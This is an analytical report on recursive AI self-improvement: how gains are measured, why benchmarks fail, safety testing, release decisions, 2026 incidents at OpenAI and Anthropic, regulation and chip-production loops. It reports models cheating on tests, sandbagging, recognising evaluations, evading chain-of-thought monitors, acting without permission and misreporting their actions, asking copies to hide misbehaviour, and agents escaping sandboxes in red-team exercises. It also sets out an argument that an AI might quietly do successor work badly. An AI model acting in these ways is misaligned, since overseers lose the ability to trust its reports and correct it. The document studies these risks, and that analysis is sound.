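Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility by dividing AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. They admit that real skills don't divide so neatly, since AI that is good at optimising algorithms is probably also good at much of mathematics and programming.

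In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithmic progress can accelerate regardless of what happens to broad capabilities. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they improve with each gain in efficiency.

Suppose successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months. If each doubling raises broad capability by 10 per cent, the growth in broad capability speeds up from about 1.7 per cent a month to 5.6. But if the first doubling adds 10 per cent and each later one adds half as much as the one before, growth slows from about 1.7 per cent a month to 0.7, even though the algorithms are improving faster.

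More exactly, broad capability accelerates only if two elasticities add up to more than 1. The first measures how strongly new algorithmic improvements respond to the efficiency already reached, counting every feedback loop. Algorithms accelerate if it is above 1. The second, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in the response of broad capability to efficiency when efficiency rises by one per cent. In the example where the gains halve, the two are about 1.6 and −1, which add up to 0.6, so broad capability does not accelerate.

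Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might solve long-standing mathematical problems and produce much better software and new materials from computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

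Rising benchmark scores wouldn't show whether an explosion was narrow or broad, because developers can train on tasks much like those in the benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero, since scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen steadily with training compute. But that index combines benchmark results, so it could keep rising even if progress slowed on work that is hard to score.

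A better test would be to count how many real examples each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job, such as operating an old government computer system. In a narrow explosion, algorithmic efficiency would grow faster and faster on the same chips, but the number of examples would hardly fall, so developers would still be buying demonstrations and environments for one job after another. The explosion would be spreading if the number fell sharply with each generation across jobs with little in common.

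A narrow explosion could also turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models keep learning while in use, from very few examples. AI could then learn new jobs by doing them, though it would still have to wait for results that take years.

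## Checking that the successor is better and safe

Developers keep the changes that raise their test scores and drop the rest. AI systems doing this research would do the same, but faster and with far more candidates. Tests therefore shape the successor at every stage, from the first small experiments to the finished model, and a fault in them can become a fault in the successor.

A poor test reduces what a developer gains by choosing the highest-scoring model. In a simplified example, a developer builds 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Ability and scores both follow bell curves. If scores match ability perfectly, the chosen version will typically be 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) more able than the average one. If the correlation between score and ability is 0.5, the advantage shrinks to 1.25, and at zero the chosen version is typically no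 better than average. The winning score is typically about as high in all three cases, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one applies.

If the correlation stays at 0.5, the gain from every round is halved, which lowers only c, the constant that sets the pace in the growth equation. If the correlation keeps falling because AI gets better at exploiting faults in the tests, r falls too, and scores could keep rising after real progress had stalled.

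### How many questions a small gain takes

Even an accurate test can have too few questions to show that a successor is better. Suppose one model answers 50 per cent of questions correctly and its successor 51 per cent, and each gets its own random set of n independent questions. The standard error of the difference, the typical size of its random variation, is about √(0.5/n). By convention, a difference is significant at the 95 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only one time in twenty. A one-point difference reaches this threshold when 1.96 × √(0.5/n) = 0.01, which requires about 19,000 questions for each model.

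Even with that many questions, a successor that really is one point better has only a 50% chance of reaching the line, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. The developer needs about 39,000 questions per model to raise that chance to 80%.

A paired test, in which both models answer the same questions, needs far fewer questions because those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. The right-hand column assumes that one model is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the questions.

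| Difference in score | Questions per model, separate sets | Questions, same set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 770 | 150 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 960 |
| 1 point | 19,000 | 3,800 |
| Half a point | 77,000 | 15,000 |

Developers can afford thousands of short questions but not thousands of realistic projects. They pay $200 to $2,000 for a practice task, so 19,000 tasks would cost between $3.8 million and $38 million before any model attempted them.

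Small gains are worth detecting because they add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have made the training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4 per cent each. METR gave six AI models the same task, starting from a version that people had already heavily optimised. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

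An AI system that tries many more ideas will find many more false successes. Of 1,000 changes that do nothing, about 25 will look like significant improvements at the 95 per cent level. Retesting those 25 on fresh questions would leave fewer than one on average, and would take little work compared with the first round. Careful testing can therefore remove many of the false successes that arise by chance, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

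### Benchmarks that wear out

The best-known measure of AI progress in software work is METR's time horizon. METR records how long people take to do a set of tasks and then gives the tasks to AI models, which succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

To locate that point, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By January 2026, METR had acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this is why METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated.

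Only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. If a model solves three of those five, its true success rate on tasks that long could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

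| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for the wrong skill, and leaving it out removes several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. That inference is reasonable while the trend holds, but an intelligence explosion would break the trend.

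Equal doublings of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability, which matters when using them to judge whether progress is speeding up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily with task length outside that range. A model family's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 quite easily, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, could be much harder to achieve.

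SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that became a standard coding test, grew less useful for other reasons. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a higher score could come from remembering them as well as from better programming.

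Scores can also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, using a scaffold that OpenAI had helped to shape, scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral scaffold. Both results are genuine, but the first shows how well OpenAI's whole system can do, while the second is better for comparing models from different developers.

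### Clean tests and messy work

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a similar objection and adds that METR timed too few people, who were too similar to its own staff. If those people were consistently slow, all of METR's time horizons would be too long, though the growth rate might still be right.

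METR accepts part of this criticism. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as much cleaner than real work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole.

Records from real projects show this kind of gap. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35 per cent. This suggests that agents had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that were at most a few hours long, although METR had put that length at 12 hours for an older model. OpenAI estimated its task lengths instead of timing people, so the two scales don't match exactly. But a developer who relied on the benchmark alone could easily give its AI research that it wasn't ready to do.

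In November 2026, METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Longer tasks would let the test measure more capable models, but they are slow and expensive to prepare. A 200-hour task takes a person five working weeks. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for work on the speedrun, timing one person on each of 100 such tasks would cost $3 million. AI can help write the tasks, but it can't shorten the time people need to complete them. If a new model arrives every month or two, a test made of such tasks may be out of date before METR finishes timing people on them.

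### Safety tests and models that recognise them

A capability test measures what a model can do, but a safety test also has to establish how the model will behave, including when nobody is watching. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. A model can become much more capable without becoming better aligned.

Detecting rare failures takes a lot of testing. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with that confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A model that passed this test could still fail 100 times a day if it carried out a million tasks a day.

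These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises or suspects it is being tested. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's responses when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can show.

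Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tempting situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 41 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 5.9 per cent of them, which understates the problem but is still alarming. If it recognises 99 per cent, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.1 per cent.

The same score can therefore be weaker evidence for one model than for the last. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, takes similar scores alongside greater awareness as a sign that alignment is getting worse. In the example, if the model recognised 70 per cent of tests instead of 41 per cent and testers still saw misbehaviour 5.9 per cent of the time, the underlying rate would have nearly doubled, to about 20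 per cent. The real figures are unknown, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

Models might also deliberately do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's biology tests suggested very little progress between the two models, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the tests and made less effort. But the groups ran different tests, which alone might explain the disagreement.

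Better behaviour can be ambiguous too. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so open, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning risks making every result look bad. METR responds that evaluators can only tell a model that has improved from one that hides its faults if they have deep access to a company's internal systems, which tests just before release can't provide.

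One source of such evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI avoids training models on whether this text looks acceptable, because that would give them a reason to hide their intentions. Even so, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. Forkast notes that Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone. Actions can reveal an attack in progress, but they are weaker evidence of why the model acted or what it will do next.

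Safety checks also take time and chips. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools, which it says takes a significant amount of compute. It has also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. Suppose faster research and short updates have cut a generation to seven weeks. If that evaluation took three weeks, the generation would last ten, and checking would take up 30 per cent of it. In a twelve-month generation, the same evaluation would take up about 6 per cent. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, warns that each faster generation leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build the next.

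### Evidence that comes too late

Developers also have to judge whether a model could automate research. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument and published its criticisms in May.

METR objected most strongly to Anthropic's use of a staff survey about the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

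METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate the key kinds of research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. So the conclusion was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came from months of use. A company that immediately used each new model to develop the next would have to judge the risk without that evidence. METR recommended that Anthropic report better early indicators of progress.

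Outside evaluators depend on the companies for most such evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies decide how much access METR gets, and that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. That access could shorten the delay before outsiders learn of a problem, but other outsiders still couldn't check evidence that METR isn't allowed to publish, such as the redacted parts of its study of Anthropic's speed.

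### AI as the evaluator

AI could take over much of the checking, because it can write tests, read every log and compare thousands of answers overnight. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running models. But people are still doing more safety work than before. The time OpenAI researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026.

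AI is weaker at deciding what to test. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, reports that METR staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, where no computer can check the answer. Models may soon improve at both tasks, but people will find it hard to tell when they have, because even experts disagree on these judgements.

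The problem gets worse when the work is beyond the evaluator's ability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Researchers hope to handle harder work by dividing it into steps that people can check, or by having one AI system look for flaws in another's work. But a project can go wrong even when each step is sound. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote working code but drew a conclusion that its experiments didn't support.

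A second AI evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each evaluator misses one in ten serious faults, together they will miss one in a hundred when their errors are independent, but still one in ten when they both miss the same faults. Models from the same developer share much of their training data and methods, so their errors probably overlap a lot.

Errors also build up over generations. Suppose each generation has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that gets past the AI evaluators. The chance that at least one gets through is 18 per cent after ten generations and 64 per cent after fifty. The risk grows faster if a faulty model helps to evaluate its successor. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in thezvi, warns that corrupted results or misleading accounts of experiments might look like ordinary work, pass both automatic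 checks and human review, and compromise the safety measures for later models.

Thorough human inspections at intervals could limit the damage. If people inspected every tenth generation and found every fault, the chance of an undiscovered fault would never exceed 18 per cent. A twelve-week inspection after every ten generations would add a fifth to the total time if each generation takes six weeks, and would more than double it if each takes one week. AI evaluators can remove most of the delay from routine tests but not from these inspections, which a developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip.

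### Whether an AI would want a successor

The law professor Peter Salib and others argue that an AI system able to design its own successor might not want to build one. People worry about creating an AI more powerful than themselves because its goals might conflict with theirs. An AI with goals of its own would face the same danger from a more capable successor. If it didn't know how to align the successor, it would risk creating something that could stop it from achieving any of its goals.

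On this argument, an intelligence explosion might have to wait until AI could solve the alignment problem, even if AI could improve capabilities much sooner. An AI that could align its successor would not have this reason to hold back.

The strength of the reason depends on what the AI expects to achieve alone. Suppose it expects to achieve 60 per cent of what it wants without a successor, 90 per cent with an aligned one, and nothing with a misaligned one. Building a successor is then worthwhile only if the chance of aligning it is above two-thirds. If the AI expects to achieve only 20 per cent alone, a chance of just over 22 per cent is enough.

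Rivals change the calculation in the same way. If another AI or company is about to build something more powerful anyway, holding back may leave the first AI with only 5 per cent of what it wants. It should then build a successor even if the chance of aligning it is 6 per cent. Two cautious AI systems could each reason this way about the other, and both would build successors that neither wanted. An AI might also expect its own developer to replace it whatever it does.

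The AI may not care what happens after it finishes its task. The argument applies only to an AI with lasting goals, and training may produce one that just tries to do whatever work it receives. Claude already leads part of the research on its successors at Anthropic, which suggests that current models don't generally refuse such work. But people still direct and supervise that research, so Claude's participation is weak evidence of how a far more independent system would behave.

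Or the AI may regard the successor as a continuation of itself, even if some of its goals changed, much as people accept that they will change as they learn. METR mentions incidents in which a model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But those instances were copies of the same model, so the incidents don't show that a model would be loyal to a different and more capable one.

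Many improvements wouldn't raise the problem. A faster kernel lets an AI run more copies of itself without changing its goals, so even an AI that feared a successor could help with a software-only explosion driven by efficiency gains. It would have reason to stop when the next step required training a new model. Or it might hide its reluctance and do the work badly, and its developers would have to work out whether it couldn't build a better model or didn't want to.

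## Releasing and using the successor

A company can use a successor for AI research without selling it to anyone. Its researchers need the model and chips to run it on, and the company controls both. Releasing the model to people outside the company takes further work, such as blocking dangerous requests and setting aside enough chips to serve customers, but the model can start helping to build the next one before the company does this work.

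OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and thezvi notes that the company had already been using the model internally, under controls similar to those for outside users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, has a separate section on internal deployment. OpenAI describes Astra as the first released model rated High for AI self-improvement, so an unreleased model may have reached that rating earlier.

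Delaying a model's release therefore does not necessarily delay the next generation. Suppose developing each model takes twelve weeks and preparing it for sale takes another six. If researchers start using the model after week twelve, the company completes a little over four generations a year, however long customers wait. If researchers also had to wait for the release, each generation would take eighteen weeks and the company would complete fewer than three a year.

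Holding a model back also widens the gap between the company's best model and the best one outsiders can examine. With a two-month delay, the internal model is about 12 per cent more capable than the public one if capability doubles each year, and 59 per cent more capable if it grows sixteenfold each year.

### What a developer gains from release

Releasing a model brings in the revenue a developer needs to justify the cost of training it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the newsletter technologik, adds that customers' use generates data for improving the model and reveals its strengths and weaknesses in real settings. A model also has little effect outside the company until it is released. The newsletter argues that people overestimate how far internal use could replace release.

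How much a developer would miss revenue and customer data depends on the kind of work and on how long it goes without them. A company with enough cash for a year of research could do without new revenue for that year. Customer data helps little with writing faster kernels, because the company's own engineers can supply the tasks and a computer can check the answers. It helps far more with jobs that nobody inside the company does.

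Releasing a model can slow research in the short run, because serving customers takes chips away from experiments. Suppose customers use 40 per cent of a company's chips, leaving 60 per cent for research. If the split stays the same, research returns to its old level only when revenue has paid for two-thirds more chips. If those chips take more than a year to arrive, research loses more than it gains in that year. A developer who expected a software-only explosion within months would therefore have a reason not to release its best model.

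### The interruptions of 2026

Safety and security problems interrupted internal work in 2026 as well as release. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in which test versions of their models had got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's response is a useful test of how much such problems can delay a leading developer:

- 20 July: OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Containers are separate software environments in which agents can run code. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running on any job in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly and then reviewed the other jobs one by one.
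- 18 August: The company announced in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).
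- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. This was only sixteen days after the company had announced the pause.
- 20 September to 1 October: After a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as having resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models after 11 days.
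- 28 September: With that pause still in force, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 17 November: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after it had cancelled GPT-6.1.

The September pause was shorter than the August pause, but it affected more of the research loop because it covered the internal use of finished models as well as training. A company that stops only training can still use its best model for code and experiments.

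OpenAI spent the September pause looking for ways out of its own restricted environments. It set teams of agents to escape, and they used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they had found, and barred internet access before it restarted training. It reported no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

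That assurance is fairly limited, since it leaves room for routes that take more effort. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found problems when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

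The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have mattered inside the company, because cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop the company's own researchers from using a model. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model took actions without users' permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had done. An agent that does this in a research project could spoil an experiment or hide a failed one.

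### What the safeguards cost in time and chips

Together, the August and September pauses stopped reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for about 25 days, about a fifth of the 120 days between the shutdown on 20 July and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The overall delay to research may have been smaller, because a lot of other work continued, or larger, because restrictions on individual jobs lasted longer than the pauses. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

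Customers had only a short wait. They were due to get GPT-6.1 Astra in October and instead got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new version as more efficient at difficult tasks, so customers also benefited from the delay.

A single pause delays every later model by the length of the pause but doesn't change the rate of progress afterwards. Repeated pauses could matter much more. Suppose each generation brings one serious incident that takes 11 days to fix. That adds 3 per cent to a generation that takes a year, but 22 per cent to one that takes seven weeks. The 11 days would also become part of the minimum generation time.

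AI might also speed up the repairs. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and its agents had already found flaws during the September pause. technologik argues that the forces speeding up AI development should also speed up monitoring and control. But the same abilities help an agent trying to escape, so the amount of security work could grow as fast as the ability to do it.

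Some slowdowns continue after a pause ends. In OpenAI's new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work being monitored. A fixed stock of chips would therefore support about 17 per cent less of that work, since what once took 100 units of compute now takes 120.

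A constant monitoring overhead only slows progress, but an overhead that grew with each generation could also keep progress from accelerating. If the overhead doubled each generation, monitoring would take more compute than the work itself after three more generations.

Monitoring also takes people's time. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If agents carried out 10,000 tasks a day and one in 1,000 set off an alert, resolving the ten alerts at half an hour each would take five hours a day. With ten times as many tasks and the same rate of alerts, it would take 50 hours a day, so the company would need more staff, fewer false alarms or AI that people trust to make the decision.

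### Calls to slow down

OpenAI paused in response to particular incidents, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a broader slowdown on 12 September 2026. In an essay quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He thought recursive self-improvement was the main force behind recent advances. He also wanted leading companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and suggested METR.

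Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI had already committed on 6 September to slowing or stopping work on systems it couldn't adequately safeguard. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, which leaves each company to decide when its safeguards are adequate.

There is little sign so far that Anthropic has slowed down. METR found that the company's models improved almost twice as fast over one year as in the period before it, and expected that the pace could increase further by default. Only about the last six weeks of that year came after Amodei's essay, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic ignored his proposal.

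Evaluators inside a company supply information that might persuade someone to slow it down, but they don't slow it down by themselves. METR's study shows how useful that information can be. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the study began well before Amodei's pledge on evaluators and was separate from it.

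McCandlish also defended the redactions in METR's report. He argued that revealing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would give away commercial secrets and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up research is useful to anyone with enough chips. But such redactions are a problem for any agreement to slow down, because rivals would have to trust an evaluator's verdict without seeing most of the evidence.

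Companies also face strong pressure not to wait. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, days before Anthropic expected to go public. An agreement that covered only release would relieve little of this pressure, since each company could keep improving its models in private and would fear that the others were doing the same.

### What the law covers

The EU AI Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the market or into service. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, also exclude a company's purely internal use of its model, provided the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore build several generations of unreleased models before most of the Act's duties applied. For the most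 powerful models that a company sells, the Act calls for managing serious risks over the model's whole life, so some duties can apply during development.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A company that finishes a model every month could start using three new models between summaries.

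New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, builds on California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state requires a company to get permission before it uses a new model in its own research. These laws could give officials earlier warning of trouble, but if a company complies, they add little to the time each generation takes.

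### How quickly the world takes up new models

Once a model is on sale, other organisations have to find uses for it, connect it to their existing systems and change how people work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this process sets the pace of change. After a method is invented, someone must turn it into useful products, people must begin to use them, and organisations must reorganise around them. In their view, people and institutions limit the speed of those later stages, so even a sudden jump in what models can do would change the economy gradually.

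A flaw that OpenAI found while testing its defences is a small example of how a fix can exist for months before it reaches users. The flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so users remained exposed.

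technologik lists many other reasons for delay, including court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition. AI might find ways around some of these obstacles, but that can take years too. In the 1990s, the Indian pharmaceutical industry got around the high cost of Western research by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs. It still needed years of trial and error, dealings with regulators and changes to its institutions before it reshaped the industry.

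A shortage of human customers might not be a lasting limit. technologik imagines someone telling an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system decides it needs 100 times more compute, so it pays a second system to build a data centre. The second pays a third to mine the materials, and the third pays a fourth to build a power plant. Almost all the trade is between machines, so it can grow without waiting for people to buy anything. But the machines still have to get permission to build, connect to power grids and test whether the drug works in people.

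The newsletter is therefore sceptical that growth in the wider economy will accelerate explosively this decade, even if models keep improving quickly. It goes too far in claiming that there are no runaway scenarios as long as AI systems follow instructions. That claim depends heavily on its condition, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised.

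Slow adoption in other industries is also weaker evidence about AI research, where new models probably spread faster than anywhere else. A hospital has to buy a new model, train its staff and satisfy its regulators before using it. An AI company already owns the model, and its researchers work alongside the people who built it. Those researchers can change the scaffold when it doesn't suit their work and can start using the model months before anyone else. The Rundown AI points out that early access gives leading developers time to work out how to use a model in research, while large inference budgets let them apply those methods at scale.

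OpenAI's researchers took up coding agents within months. By mid-August 2026, the tenth who used them most were each using more than $7,000 worth a day at OpenAI's published prices. Over 250 working days, an outside customer would pay at least $1.75 million per researcher for that much use, which few university laboratories could afford. OpenAI has not disclosed its own costs.

Adoption was uneven even inside OpenAI, where a researcher at the 90th percentile used agents roughly twelve times as much as the median researcher. Some of that difference must reflect the kind of work, since running large experiments gives agents more to do than thinking about a theory. Some of it may also be because many researchers hadn't yet learned to use agents as well as their colleagues, in which case the company could still speed up without a better model.

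Slow adoption outside the company can still affect its research by limiting revenue. technologik quotes Amodei explaining why he couldn't buy $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027: if Anthropic bought enough for tenfold annual growth and revenue grew only fivefold, the company would go bankrupt. For example, a developer with $50 billion of revenue that expected tenfold growth would plan for $500 billion the following year. Fivefold growth would bring in $250 billion, half of what it needed to pay for chips it had already ordered.

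## Getting more chips, power and money

A developer with growing revenue can order more chips, and AI could help to design better ones and eventually to build the factories that make them. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops:

- Software: AI improves algorithms, training data and scaffolds, and the better AI that results does more of the same work.
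- Chip technology: AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the lithography machines. Better chips then run more and better AI.
- Chip production: AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

They expect AI to automate the loops in that order. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have their own records of it to train on. Chip engineers work at other companies and often learn their skills from an experienced colleague, so AI developers have less data on their work to train on. Automating mines and factories would also require advanced robots.

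| Loop | Main delay today | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

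These probabilities are rough judgements about what happens once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The room for improvement is even less certain. Only about a hundredfold of the gain in chip technology could come from the current kind of chip.

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because factories and robots can multiply without new ideas. If robots can build everything they need, including more robots, doubling their number doubles output, and any improvement in their design raises it further. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop, but Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

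### How much AI could shorten the delays

A better algorithm can run on every chip a developer owns as soon as staff install it, but a better chip design only improves chips made afterwards. At recent growth rates, the chips made in the past nine months supply roughly half of the world's AI computing power. Suppose factories keep making the same number of chips each month, but a new design makes each new chip twice as fast. The world would have about 19 per cent more computing power after three months than with the old design, and about 48 per cent more after a year.

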